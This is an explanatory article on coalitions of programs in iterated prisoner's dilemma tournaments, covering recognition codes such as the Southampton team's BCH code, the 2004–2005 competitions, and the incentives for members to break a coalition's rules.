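# Internal Defection and Stability in Coalitions of Programs in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma

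## The game, the tournaments and the programs

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both act selfishly than if neither does. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation studied it in early 1950 by having two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later added the story about two prisoners to explain the game to an audience of psychologists. Since around 1980, researchers have run tournaments in which computer programs play the repeated version, the iterated prisoner's dilemma, against one another. Some of these programs recognise each other during play and act together against everyone else. Such groups have won tournaments, and some have broken up because a member stopped following the arrangement.

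### One turn

Each turn, both players simultaneously choose to "cooperate" or "defect". The table shows the row player's points.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 |

Each payoff has a customary letter. T (the temptation) is the 5 for defecting on a cooperator, R (the reward) is the 3 for mutual cooperation, P (the punishment) is the 1 for mutual defection, and S (the sucker's payoff) is the 0 for cooperating with a defector. The numbers may vary as long as T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025, *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*).

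The first condition creates the dilemma. Defecting earns 5 points rather than 3 against a cooperator, and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. Defection is better in both cases, so two players who each reason this way get 1 point each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

The second condition is that two players score more by always cooperating than by alternately exploiting each other, with one defecting while the other cooperates. Players who alternate get 5 and 0 on successive turns, an average of 2.5, while players who always cooperate average 3. The condition also matters for groups of programs. A pair earns 6 points in total when both cooperate, 5 when one exploits the other, and 2 when both defect. Each turn that one program lets its partner exploit it, the pair scores one point less than if both had cooperated, so a group that concentrates its points on one member this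 way lowers its total.

### Why repetition helps

A match is a series of turns between the same two programs, each of which can base its next move on the moves so far. A defection can now bring a cost in later turns. This helps only if the players don't know which turn is the last. Suppose both know that the match ends at turn 200. Nothing can follow a defection there, so both defect at turn 200. But then nothing done at turn 199 can affect turn 200, so both defect at turn 199 as well, and the argument runs back to the first turn. Game theorists call this backward induction. (People playing long matches of known length mostly ignore it until the last few turns, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), an entry revised in 2025.)

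When the end is uncertain the argument has nowhere to start. Four simple strategies will be enough to show what happens then:

- *Always cooperate* cooperates in every turn.
- *Always defect* defects in every turn.
- *Tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first turn and afterwards repeats the opponent's previous move.
- *Grim trigger* cooperates until the opponent defects once, and defects in every turn after that.

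Defecting against an opponent that plays grim trigger yields 5 points instead of 3 on that turn, but at most 1 instead of 3 on every later turn. One later turn cancels the 2-point gain and a second puts the defector behind, so cooperation is the better policy if further turns are likely enough. The mathematician John Nash saw this early, in his comments on a draft of Flood's report. He described the grim strategy and pointed out that it is an equilibrium in the game of indefinite length, meaning that neither of two players using it could gain by switching to another strategy.

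### Adding up points: the round robin

Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments of this game and invited academics and readers of computer hobby magazines to submit programs. Each tournament was a round robin in which every program played a match against every other and against a copy of itself, and the program with the highest score over all its matches won. The first tournament drew 14 entries and the second 63. Tit-for-tat, which Anatol Rapoport submitted, won both. In the second, Axelrod hid the length of the matches from the entrants. He had drawn five lengths at random beforehand, but his report lists only four (63, 77, 151 and 308 turns). Knight and colleagues worked out from the reported average that the fifth must have been 156.

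A small example shows what this kind of scoring rewards. Let the four strategies above meet in matches of 200 turns.

| Score of | against always cooperate | against always defect | against tit-for-tat | against grim trigger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 600 | 0 | 600 | 600 | 1,800 |
| Always defect | 1,000 | 200 | 204 | 204 | 1,608 |
| Tit-for-tat | 600 | 199 | 600 | 600 | 1,999 |
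| Grim trigger | 600 | 199 | 600 | 600 | 1,999 |

A program does well here by collecting many points from many partners, and beating individual opponents helps very little. Tit-for-tat shares first place without ever outscoring its opponent in a match, and always defect finishes last although no opponent ever outscores it.

The ranking also depends heavily on which other programs have entered. Against only always-defect programs, tit-for-tat would lose about a point in the first turn of each match and never recover it. Knight and colleagues ran the surviving code of Axelrod's second tournament again, repeating the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63 per cent of the repetitions, and another original entry, by Otto Borufsen, won about 31 per cent. They then put the original entries into a field of 272 strategies, where Borufsen's program did best of the originals, in 16th place,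 ahead of tit-for-tat. Axelrod's result was therefore reproducible but specific to a field in which programs cooperated in three turns out of four. Round robins have nonetheless remained a common test for new strategies. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020) addresses the dependence on the field by running 195 strategies through 45,686 different tournaments.

Because a program's score depends on which other programs it plays, an entrant can also try to raise that score by submitting some of those programs.

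### Multiplying copies: the population tournament

In the other main format, programs come in copies. All the copies play, and the organiser then reallocates them according to score, which completes one generation. The next generation starts from the new proportions. The usual rule is

new share = old share × (the program's average score ÷ the average score of the whole population).

If the four strategies each start with a quarter of the population, their average scores per match are 450 for always cooperate, 402 for always defect, and 499.75 for both tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The population average is about 463. In the second generation, tit-for-tat and grim trigger each make up 27.0 per cent of the population, always cooperate 24.3 per cent and always defect 21.7 per cent.

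Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007) used another version in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*. They kept a finite population and filled each new generation by repeatedly drawing two players at random and copying the higher scorer. The outcome depends more on chance than it does with the formula.

Under the formula, only relative scores affect the shares. Doubling every score would leave the shares unchanged, and a program gains as much from halving every other program's score as from doubling its own. A round robin also ranks programs against each other, but only once, whereas small margins compound in a population tournament. A program that scores 1 per cent more than a rival in every generation will have increased its numbers relative to that rival by a factor of 2.7 after a hundred generations.

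The programs also change the mix of opponents as the tournament goes on. In a population of always cooperate and tit-for-tat, every program earns 600 points per match. A handful of always-defect programs added to this population would earn 1,000 from each unconditional cooperator and 204 from each tit-for-tat player. They spread if unconditional cooperators make up about half the population or more, and dwindle if there are fewer. As they spread, they reduce the share of unconditional cooperators, which made them successful. Any program that comes to dominate will meet mostly copies of itself, so it needs to score well against them. Always defect earns 1 point a turn in such matches, a third of what tit-for-tat earns against its own copies.

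When several programs give up their own points so that one program can score more, the effect differs greatly between the two formats. In a round robin, the favoured program loses nothing by this, because the helpers stay in the field until the last match however badly they do. In a population tournament, low scorers lose copies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, helpers of this kind can be expected to die out quickly, and the favoured program would then face its strongest competitors alone.

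That expectation holds for helpers that score badly, but not all helpers do. Rogers and colleagues studied tournaments with noise, in which a move is sometimes accidentally reversed (typically about one time in ten). Noise breaks down cooperation between strategies such as tit-for-tat, because one accidental defection sets off a string of retaliations. Once the helpers had identified one another, they cooperated despite these accidents. With two helpers, only one outside program scored higher on average than they did. With three or four, the helpers ranked directly behind the program they were helping.

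### Programs and their authors

The programs are fixed rules with no desire to win. The functions that survive from Axelrod's second tournament take six numbers as input: the opponent's last move, the turn number, the two scores so far, a random number and the program's own last move. They return 0 to cooperate or 1 to defect. The working part of tit-for-tat is a single line that copies the opponent's last move.

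Authors may want the prize or credit for a clever design. Whether a group of programs contains a conflict of interest therefore depends on who wrote them and what those people stand to gain, and one can't tell from the moves.

An author could enter twenty programs, nineteen of them written to let the twentieth exploit them. The nineteen would do badly and the twentieth would win, but she would have no reason to object, since the winner is also hers. Her problems would be technical, especially how the programs identify each other. If twenty authors instead agreed to enter the same twenty programs, one each, and all kept the agreement, every match would go exactly as before. But nineteen of them would be giving up their own chance to win so that someone else could, and any of them could change a few lines before submitting without the others seeing. Agreeing to enter twenty identical programs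 that cooperate with each other would reduce this conflict but not remove it, because only one entry can come first and a small edge over the other nineteen may decide which.

In 2004, a single research team from the University of Southampton entered a group of programs in a tournament and won. Such a win shows that coordination works, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the same programs would have kept coordinating if a different person had entered each one.

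In practice the two cases can be hard to separate. Organisers have tried to curb large groups by limiting how many programs each author may enter, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such limits are difficult or impossible to enforce. An author can ask friends to submit the extra programs. If the friends can write the code as they like, the group then has several interests behind it instead of one.

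### Coalitions and internal defection

A *coalition* is a set of programs whose authors arranged before the tournament for them to treat each other differently from everyone else. Programs outside the coalition are *outsiders*. Two tit-for-tat programs cooperate with each other for a whole match, but they do not form a coalition, because each applies the same rule to every opponent. The members of a coalition may all cooperate with each other, or the *ordinary members* may let a *leader* exploit them.

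*Internal defection* means breaking the coalition's rules while the other members still treat the program as one of their own. It differs from the move called "defect", which the rules sometimes require. *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Slany and Kienreich, 2006) describes a group strategy, named after the Cosa Nostra, in which a "Godfather" program defects to exploit a "Hitman" program that cooperates. The rules prescribe the Godfather's defections, but a Hitman that defected during this exploitation would break them. The Godfather would then stop treating its opponent as a Hitman and switch to an ordinary strategy such as grim trigger. The Hitman must also defect against outsiders to hold their scores down. If it cooperated with them instead, and earned more by doing so, that would also be internal defection.

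The payoffs might tempt an author to write a program that defects against its own coalition. In an equal coalition, a member that defects against a cooperating partner gets 5 points for that turn instead of 3. In a coalition with a leader, an ordinary member that defects instead of letting the leader exploit it gets 1 instead of 0.

Repetition makes cooperation possible between two selfish players, and within a match it can also discourage breaches of a coalition's rules. A program can answer a breach by defecting for the remaining turns, as the Godfather program does if it falls back on grim trigger. But in these tournaments a program normally starts every match without any record of earlier ones. A program that cheats one member therefore meets the next with no record of the cheating, and it can save each breach for late in the match, when few turns remain for an answer. Rogers and colleagues,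 who wrote all of their team's programs themselves, left open how team players might exploit one another to their own advantage. For a coalition with many authors, the main problem is whether it can last when each member could do better by breaking its rules.

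## How programs in a coalition recognise each other and divide the work

Programs in a tournament can communicate only through their moves, so the members of a coalition have to identify each other by how they play, and early enough to use the rest of the match.

An early, crude solution appeared in a 1993 article by Delahaye and Mathieu, to which Rogers and colleagues trace their design. The coalition's ordinary members defected for the first fifty turns of every match and cooperated from then on. The tournament allowed a program to leave a match at any time and collect 2 points for each remaining turn. Most programs left when they met an ordinary member, since 2 points a turn is better than the 1 point from mutual defection. The coalition's leader stayed past the fiftieth turn and then defected against an opponent that always cooperated. If it earned 1 point a turn while waiting and 5 afterwards,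 staying earned it more than leaving in any match of more than 66 turns. The ordinary members did badly, but the leader won consistently. The arrangement depended on the exit rule, because without it other programs would also have stayed, and any that kept defecting could have exploited the ordinary members as the leader did.

### The opening code

The Southampton team replaced the long wait with a short recognition code. Rogers and colleagues write the code as a binary word in which 1 stands for cooperate and 0 for defect. A member plays its word at the start of every match, whatever the opponent does, while comparing the opponent's moves with its stored words. An equal coalition needs only one word. If the opponent's opening matches it, the member cooperates for the rest of the match; otherwise it defects throughout the remaining rounds.

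A led coalition has two words, one for the leader and one for the ordinary members. What each program does after the opening depends on which word it has seen:

| | Opponent played the leader's code | Opponent played the ordinary members' code | Opponent played neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader** | always cooperates | always defects | cooperates twice, then plays tit-for-tat |
| **Ordinary member** | always cooperates | always cooperates | always defects |

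(The leader needs a rule for meeting its own code because every program in a round robin also plays a copy of itself.)

Suppose the code takes seven turns of a 200-turn match. In the remaining 193 turns, the leader earns 965 points against an ordinary member, which gets nothing. Two ordinary members playing each other earn 579 points each. An outsider playing an ordinary member can earn at most 193.

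The leader tries to cooperate with outsiders because it needs the points, and leaves the ordinary members to lower the outsiders' scores. It cooperates twice before starting tit-for-tat to try to restore cooperation with opponents that the defections in the code have provoked. This works with forgiving opponents but not with grim trigger. Rogers and colleagues knew that tit-for-tat was not the strongest strategy for a leader, but chose it because it is well understood and they wanted to measure what the team added.

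The second word protects the coalition against outsiders. An outsider that happened to play the ordinary members' code would gain only their cooperation, which they would withdraw if the outsider kept defecting. Only the leader's code makes them submit to exploitation, and an outsider can't learn that code by playing against ordinary members.

Members of a coalition can also share one opening sequence and signal their roles afterwards. *Collective Strategies with a Master-slave Mechanism Dominate in Spatial Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2018) tests a design in which every member opens with cooperate, defect, cooperate, cooperate, defect. On the sixth turn a leader cooperates and an ordinary member defects, so each can identify the other's role. From then on the leader defects and the ordinary member cooperates. Every program starts as a leader and has a 70 per cent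 probability in each generation of permanently becoming an ordinary member. Such a coalition has many leaders, which cooperate with each other.

The CosaNostra group has the same two roles as the Southampton team but a much shorter opening. According to *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, the Godfather opens with cooperation and the Hitman with defection. One move is not enough to distinguish members from outsiders, so both programs also check that the opponent keeps to the agreed pattern, including a three-turn exchange that they repeat at varying intervals. The Godfather loses 5 to 9 points in each exchange. It plays a forgiving variant of tit-for-tat against outsiders.

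In the published code, a Hitman opens with defection but classifies any opponent that does the same as an outsider, because the Godfather opens with cooperation. Two Hitmen therefore defect against each other for the rest of the match. They earn about 1 point a turn from each other, while Southampton's ordinary members earn 3. This doesn't affect the Godfather's score, but it makes a Hitman a much weaker program than its Southampton counterpart.

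### How long the code should be

A short code is easy to match by accident. There are 2^L possible openings of L moves, and a led coalition uses two of them. If an outsider is equally likely to play any opening, the probability that a member correctly identifies it as an outsider is

1 − 2/2^L.

The probability of avoiding a false recognition is 0.750 with three moves and 0.984 with seven. Each additional move halves the risk but uses up a turn in every match.

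Rogers and colleagues tried code lengths from 1 to 16 moves in tournaments with 200-turn matches and 18 outsiders. They measured the benefit by dividing the leader's score by that of an independent tit-for-tat program in the same tournament. Without noise, codes of about seven moves did best. Shorter codes did much worse, and longer ones only slightly worse. The best length did not depend on the size of the coalition or the number of outsiders.

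A rough calculation shows why the best length is about seven moves. Suppose a false match ruins all 200 turns. Extending the code from six moves to seven lowers the risk from 3.1 to 1.6 per cent, which saves about three turns per match on average and uses one. An eighth move saves 1.6 turns, but a ninth saves only 0.8, less than the one turn it uses. A longer code would be worthwhile in longer matches.

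With noise, the code also has to arrive intact. If each move misfires with probability γ, two members recognise each other only if all L moves of both players come out as intended, which has probability

(1 − γ)^(2L).

At the usual noise level of γ = 0.1, the two requirements conflict sharply:

| Code length L | Probability of identifying an outsider | Probability that two members recognise each other |
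|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000 | 0.810 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.656 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.531 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.430 |
| 7 | 0.984 | 0.229 |

With noise, the seven-move code that works best without it would fail in more than three quarters of the meetings between members. A three-move code did best in the noisy experiments, but it still lets a quarter of outsiders pass as members and fails in nearly half of the meetings between members.

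When recognition fails, the leader's score depends on whose code the noise has damaged. If it is the ordinary member's, the leader plays tit-for-tat against a program that still submits to it, and both score about 3 points a turn. If it is the leader's, both programs defect and score 1. With a three-move code, the leader would average about 3.5 points a turn against its own members, instead of the intended 5. This estimate assumes that a damaged code always looks like an outsider's opening, and it ignores later misfires.

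### Codes that survive noise

In information theory, the standard way to send a recognisable word through a channel that sometimes flips a symbol is to use an error-correcting code. The code adds redundant symbols so that the receiver can reconstruct the word even if some symbols arrive wrong.

The best of those that Rogers and colleagues tried was a Bose–Chaudhuri–Hocquenghem (BCH) code known as [15,5], which turns a word of five symbols into an opening of fifteen moves. There are 32,768 possible openings of that length, but only 32 of them are valid, and any two valid ones differ in at least seven moves. If up to three moves misfire, the result is therefore still closer to the intended opening than to any other valid one, and the opponent can decode it correctly. Recognition fails only if four or more of a player's fifteen moves misfire. The probability that two members recognise each other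 is

[Σ C(15, k) γ^k (1 − γ)^(15 − k)]², summed over k = 0, 1, 2, 3,

where C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k moves out of fifteen. For γ = 0.1 the four terms are 0.206, 0.343, 0.267 and 0.129. They add up to 0.944, and squaring gives 0.892. The probability of identifying an outsider depends on the five-symbol word that is left after decoding, so it is 1 − 2/2^5, or 0.937.

Rogers and colleagues compared this code with the plain three-move code and with two versions of the Hamming code, a simpler error-correcting code that turns four symbols into seven moves and corrects one error. The last column gives the score of a leader with four ordinary members, as a multiple of tit-for-tat's score.

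| Code | Moves | Identifying an outsider | Mutual recognition | Leader's score ÷ tit-for-tat's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3 | 0.750 | 0.531 | 1.141 |
| Hamming, one block | 7 | 0.875 | 0.723 | 1.184 |
| Hamming, two blocks | 14 | 0.992 | 0.523 | 1.159 |
| BCH [15,5] | 15 | 0.937 | 0.892 | 1.221 |

(For the two-block code the paper prints 0.527, but its own formula gives 0.523.)

The two-block code is almost as long as the BCH code but corrects only one error in each half, so members recognise each other no more often than with three plain moves. The BCH code takes 7.5 per cent of a 200-turn match, twice as much as would be sensible without noise. It is still worth using because, by the same rough calculation as before, it raises the leader's average against its own members from about 3.5 points a turn to about 4.7.

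These probabilities are averages over all possible words, but real opponents don't choose their opening moves at random. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates once and then repeats the member's code one turn late. If the ordinary members' code, delayed by one turn and preceded by a cooperation, matched the leader's code, the members would treat every tit-for-tat program as the leader. For the competitions, the team therefore tested all the candidate words against its 18 test programs and kept the two that led to the fewest mistakes.

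With the BCH code and 10 per cent noise, a coalition needed few members to win against the 18 outsiders. A leader with one ordinary member produced the tournament winner in 48 per cent of the runs, a leader with two in 86 per cent and a leader with four in 96 per cent. But the outsiders included no rival coalition, and several were very simple, such as a program that moves at random.

### The competitions of 2004 and 2005

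Graham Kendall of the University of Nottingham organised two competitions to mark the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's work, and this time entrants could submit more than one program. Each competition had a noise-free league and a noisy one.

Rogers and colleagues entered four teams of 28 programs in the 2004 competition, 112 programs in all and just over half of the 223 entries. All of them used the one-block Hamming code, and the teams combined two designs for the leader with two for the ordinary members. Slany and Kienreich also counted 112 Southampton programs, although they were not sure that all 112 acted as one group. Grossman (2004), in *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma*, a report for *Wired*, put the number at 60.

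Southampton leaders took the first three places in the noise-free league. The best of them scored 117,057 points, 16 per cent more than the best outsider, a grim trigger program that scored 100,611. Rogers and colleagues report a margin of 13 per cent over the best competing program but don't name the league. That figure doesn't fit the noise-free scores, so it probably refers to the noisy league, which Southampton also won. The University of Southampton (2004) announced that its solution "beats the standard tit-for-tat strategy", but the winning leader played tit-for-tat against outsiders and got its advantage from the other Southampton programs.

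Nick Jennings, who led the team, told Grossman that they had entered far too many programs and would have won with around 20. The 2005 competition roughly tested this, because the organisers limited each institution to 20 entries. Southampton entered a single team that used the BCH code. But many more researchers had written their own coalitions by then.

Slany and Kienreich's CosaNostra won the noise-free league in 2005, in a field of 192 programs. They report that it had 20 Hitmen. Au counts 19 Hitmen and the Godfather in that year's noisy league, which would fit the limit of 20 (*An Analysis of Derived Belief Strategy's Performance*, 2006). Slany and Kienreich also submitted a leader under the name of an invented Romanian student, and it came fifth in the noise-free league. Representatives of different coalitions took three of the top four places in that league.

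The noisy league of 2005 had 165 programs, which played 200-turn matches in five separate runs. *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (Au and Nau, 2006) gives the average scores per match. The leader of Southampton's coalition won with 433.8, 5 per cent ahead of the leader of Jia-wei Li's coalition, which scored 414.1. The best program without a coalition was Au and Nau's Derived Belief Strategy, which is designed to detect whether an unexpected move was an accident. It scored 408.0, 6 per cent less than the winner. The CosaNostra Godfather did not reach the top 25.

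Au and Nau also counted how often each leader exploited its own members by defecting while they cooperated. Southampton's leader did so in 64 per cent of turns, Li's in 47 per cent and the Godfather in 10 per cent. Noise reverses at least one of the two moves in 19 per cent of turns, so even flawless exploitation would show up in only 81 per cent. The fifteen turns of code and the meetings in which recognition fails lower the expected figure for Southampton's design to about 67 per cent, so the code worked almost as well in the competition as it should in theory.

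CosaNostra won the noise-free league, but in the noisy one it had the least success of the three coalitions in exploiting its own members. This also follows from its design, because its programs treat almost any unexpected move as proof that the opponent is not a member. With a misfire in nearly every fifth turn, the exploitation lasts only about five turns on average before one of the programs breaks it off. The Godfather and its Hitmen spent 77 per cent of their turns in mutual defection. Slany and Kienreich acknowledge that they did not design the group for noise, and they suggest tolerating some mistakes.

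To find out how much the leaders' success depended on the size of their coalitions, Au removed equal numbers of ordinary members from the three coalitions in the noisy league and recalculated the averages. For every member removed from each coalition, the Derived Belief Strategy's average rose by 3.9 points and that of Southampton's leader by only 0.33. The Derived Belief Strategy overtook Southampton's leader once each coalition had lost nine of its nineteen ordinary members. Au was assessing his own program, but the method is sound because the matches in a round robin don't affect one another. Jennings's estimate of 20 was therefore about right for a field with other coalitions, since ten ordinary members per coalition would not have been enough to keep Southampton's leader ahead.

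The result looks less impressive for the coalition as a whole. The twenty Southampton programs averaged 379.9 and Li's twenty averaged 351.7, both well below the Derived Belief Strategy's 408.0.

### Four types of coalition and the size each needs

Slany and Kienreich classify coalitions by whether they have a leader and how their members treat outsiders. They call a coalition of equals a democracy and one with a leader an empire. During peace, members play a good ordinary strategy against outsiders. At war, all members of a democracy always defect against outsiders, but in an empire only the ordinary members do. The four types are democracy during peace, democracy at war, empire during peace and empire at war.

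For simplicity, the comparison of the types leaves out the turns spent on recognition and assumes that programs at peace earn R from each other, while a fight earns both sides P. The population has 100 programs with a single coalition of 20, ignoring the leader in the count. The table shows how many points a program earns if it plays one turn against every other program.

| Coalition | Leader, or member if equal | Outsider | Difference |
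|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, at peace | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Equal, fighting | 140 | 260 | −120 |
| Led, at peace | 340 | 300 | +40 |
| Led, fighting | 340 | 260 | +80 |

Fighting hurts an equal coalition of this size because its members pay for it themselves. Let w be the number of fighting members in a population of n. Each of them earns R from the w members and P from everyone else, and each peaceful program earns R from the other peaceful programs and P from the w fighters:

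- fighting member: Rw + P(n − w)
- peaceful program: R(n − w) + Pw

The difference is (R − P)(2w − n), which is positive only if w is greater than n/2. An equal fighting coalition therefore outscores an equal peaceful one only if the fighting coalition makes up more than half of the population. The size of the peaceful coalition does not matter, because its members earn the same as any other peaceful program.

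The threshold is one half if both sides lose the same amount in a fight. If outsiders are slow to retaliate against a defection, the fighters earn a little more from the fight than their opponents do, and a somewhat smaller coalition is enough.

In a led coalition, the leader stays at peace with outsiders and loses nothing when its ordinary members fight them. With m ordinary members, the leader is (T − R)m points ahead of outsiders if those members are at peace with outsiders and (T − P)m ahead if they fight them. At the usual payoffs these leads are 2m and 4m, so fighting doubles the lead whatever the coalition's size.

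These formulas assume that the leader plays as well against outsiders as the best independent program. If it averages only B points a turn against them, where the best independent program averages A, it needs enough ordinary members to make up the difference. Slany and Kienreich find that the coalition must have more than

- (A − B)/(T − B) × n ordinary members if they are at peace
- (A − B)/(T − B − P + A) × n ordinary members if they fight.

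With A = 3 and B = 2.5, these come to 20 and 11 per cent of the population. A fighting coalition therefore needs about half as many members to make a mediocre leader win, which helps to explain how a leader that played plain tit-for-tat could win against more refined programs.

A coalition can compensate for almost any weakness by having more members. For 2004, Slany and Kienreich had also submitted an "emperor" with 11,110 programs to serve it, but the organisers admitted only one of them. Slany and Kienreich calculate that a hundred more ordinary members would have raised their Godfather from sixth place with 96,291 points to first with 196,291, 43 per cent more than Southampton's best leader would have had. In a 200-turn match, each extra member gives its own leader 1,000 points and every other program 200.

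Slany and Kienreich also conclude that an equal fighting coalition can beat the leader of a led one only if it has more than (T − P)/(R − P) times as many members, which at the usual payoffs means more than twice as many. This result holds only if the two coalitions fill the whole population. The proof assumes that members of the equal coalition earn R from all third parties, but in the comparison with a peaceful coalition, fighting members earn P from everyone outside.

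The correct condition is stricter. Let the equal fighting coalition have d members and the led coalition e ordinary members, and let there be o other programs, all at peace with the leader. Then the scores are

- member of the equal coalition: Rd + P(e + o)
- leader of the led coalition: Te + Ro + Pd

and the member scores higher if

d > o + (T − P)/(R − P) × e.

At the usual payoffs, members of the equal coalition outscore the leader only if d, the number of members, is greater than 2e + o, where o is the number of other programs. In a population of 100 with e = 20, the coalition therefore needs 61 members. That leaves 19 other programs, and each member earns 222 points to the leader's 218. Slany and Kienreich's condition would require only 41 members, but there would then be 39 other programs, and each member would earn 182 points to the leader's 258.

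Despite the mistake, a large enough equal coalition can still defeat a leader, but the size it needs is different. Being twice the size of a small rival might take only a modest number of programs. Under the corrected condition, the equal coalition always needs more than half of the population plus half a program for each ordinary member of the led coalition.

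## What a member gains by breaking the coalition's rules

A coalition's size helps its leader only as long as the members follow the rules, and an ordinary member gives up points by following them.

In this example, a coalition has a leader and 20 ordinary members that fight. The other 80 programs in the population are outsiders that cooperate with any program that cooperates with them. Every program plays one turn against each of the other 100. As before, the example leaves out recognition.

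| Program | From the leader | From ordinary members | From outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | – | 20 × 5 = 100 | 80 × 3 = 240 | 340 |
| Outsider | 3 | 20 × 1 = 20 | 79 × 3 = 237 | 260 |
| Loyal ordinary member | 0 | 19 × 3 = 57 | 80 × 1 = 80 | 137 |
| Ordinary member that doesn't fight | 0 | 19 × 3 = 57 | 80 × 3 = 240 | 297 |

The program in the last row keeps every rule inside the coalition but cooperates with outsiders. This more than doubles its score and moves it from the bottom of the ranking to second place. It finishes 35 points ahead of the outsiders, which now score 262 each, because the other members still defect against them but do not punish it.

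Two weblog posts described this temptation in October 2004, soon after the press reported Southampton's win. *Rumors of Tit-for-Tat's Death Greatly Exaggerated* (2004) imagines a mutant of the Southampton program that differs only in playing tit-for-tat against outsiders, and argues that the mutant would do better than the original. The post makes an exception for a program whose role is fixed as an ordinary member, which it expects to do badly either way. That exception is unnecessary in the example, because there is only one leader and a member loses only 3 points by submitting to it.

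*Strong Reciprocity Rules OK* (2004) proposes a mutant that always defects against the leader and plays tit-for-tat with everyone else. If it still opens with the members' code, it scores 298. Of the 161 points it gains over a loyal member, 160 come from not fighting and one from defying the leader.

The same post slightly overstates the case when it claims that ordinary members have "exactly no incentive to participate", because a member gains 38 points when fellow members cooperate with it instead of fighting it. But it loses 163 points by carrying out its duties, 160 for the fight and 3 for the leader. An author who took her program out of the coalition would therefore score 262, which is 125 more than a loyal member. If she kept it in the coalition but quietly stopped fighting, she would score 35 more than by leaving.

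### Five ways to break the rules

Not fighting is one of five forms of internal defection. The table shows the effect of each form separately, for a single member that is otherwise loyal.

| Breach | Member's gain | Who loses | Which programs can detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing the leader | 1 to 3 per turn | The leader, 2 to 4 per turn | The leader |
| Not fighting outsiders | 160 per turn | The leader, 2 points of its lead over each outsider | Only outsiders |
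| Exploiting a fellow member | 2 once, then −2 per turn | The fellow member | The fellow member, one turn later |
| Posing as the leader | 41 per turn | Each fellow member, 3 per turn; the leader, 2 | None with certainty |
| Forming a faction | Depends on its size | Mainly the leader | Depends on the faction's signal |

**Refusing the leader.** A member that defects instead of submitting gains 1 point, and the gain can grow to 3 if the leader stops exploiting it and the two start cooperating. The leader detects the defection immediately but has no way to punish it, since submitting already gave the member the lowest payoff in the game.

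A member gains very little by refusing to submit to the leader, but widespread refusal does the leader great damage. If all 20 members refused and the leader kept defecting, the leader would score 260 and tie with the outsiders. If all 20 submitted but stopped fighting the outsiders, the leader would still score 340, against 300 for the outsiders. Members therefore have the least reason to break the duty that the leader needs most. A coalition whose authors don't trust each other could drop the fight, which would remove nearly all of the temptation to break the rules and keep half of the leader's lead. This would work only with a good leader, because a mediocre one needs about twice as many members to win without the fight.

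A member that doesn't fight outsiders breaks the rules only in matches that fellow members never observe, and it follows every rule in its matches with them. Coalitions in tournaments in 2001 and 2020 included mimics.

The gain doesn't shrink when other members do the same, because a member that stops fighting scores 297 however many others have stopped. The outsiders gain 2 points each time a member stops, and once 19 have stopped, the outsiders overtake those members with 298. Every member still has more than twice the points it would have earned by fighting. The fight is not a prisoner's dilemma among the ordinary members, because they would all be better off if they all broke the rule. An equal fighting coalition of this size has the same weakness, and it has no leader who benefits.

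People can use the results of a competition to detect a defection that the programs could not detect during play. Au identified the three large coalitions of 2005 from the results, and a member that scored twice as much as its fellows would stand out in such data. In a round robin, however, this discovery comes too late to change any match.

In the competition entries by Rogers and colleagues, each ordinary member checked that a recognised fellow member kept cooperating. If it did not, the program assumed it had misidentified the other player and began to defect. This check punishes defection as grim trigger does, so a member gains by defecting against a fellow member only in the last turn or, when the match length is uncertain, only if it can expect less than one further turn on average.

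A member that exploited all 19 fellow members in the last turn of their matches, the best time to do it, would gain only 38 points in the whole tournament. It would gain 160 × 200 = 32,000 points by not fighting in matches of 200 turns.

In noisy games, Rogers and colleagues had to make some allowance for misfired moves, and a member could hide deliberate defections within it. If one move in ten misfires, each hidden defection would add about 1.5 points on average. Ten per match would gain the member about 15 points, still far fewer than it would lose in the fight.

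Whoever writes an ordinary member already has the code needed to pose as the leader, because every ordinary member must contain that code to recognise the leader. Rogers and colleagues considered posing as the leader the only remaining way to exploit their ordinary members, but thought it extremely unlikely because an outsider has little chance of learning the code.

The CosaNostra group has a more elaborate defence. According to *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a program that cooperated at random in one move out of ten might happen to imitate a Godfather that repeated its signal every ten turns. The Godfather therefore switches among intervals of 8, 15, 19 and 26 turns and announces the next one in each exchange. This guards against accidental imitation but not against an insider, because the Hitman accepts whatever interval its opponent announces.

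A member that posed as the leader and kept defecting against outsiders would score 178. If it cooperated with outsiders instead, it would score 338, the same as the real leader, which would now earn 3 points from it instead of 5. The impostor could also defect against the real leader and win by 340 to 335, because under the basic Southampton rules a leader always cooperates with its own code. No other breach lets a single program take first place in the example. Other members could not detect the fraud, because the impostor would play the leader's code and then exploit them as the rules prescribe. The leader could not treat its own code as proof of fraud either, because in a round robin it also plays a copy of itself.

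Assigning roles by score would encourage the same fraud. A commenter on *Rumors of Tit-for-Tat's Death Greatly Exaggerated* suggested that two members could exchange their current scores in the opening and let the lower scorer submit. The commenter also expected programs to start lying about their scores.

An impostor may not need to know the code. In a 2005 league for single entries, Slany and Kienreich noticed that two of the lowest-ranked programs kept cooperating while the top two defected against them, though neither kept cooperating when a standard program defected. Slany and Kienreich first suspected a hidden coalition, but one of the top two programs was their own, and they had arranged nothing. They concluded that the top programs' routines for repairing broken cooperation had happened to produce the sequence of moves that made the low-ranked programs submit.

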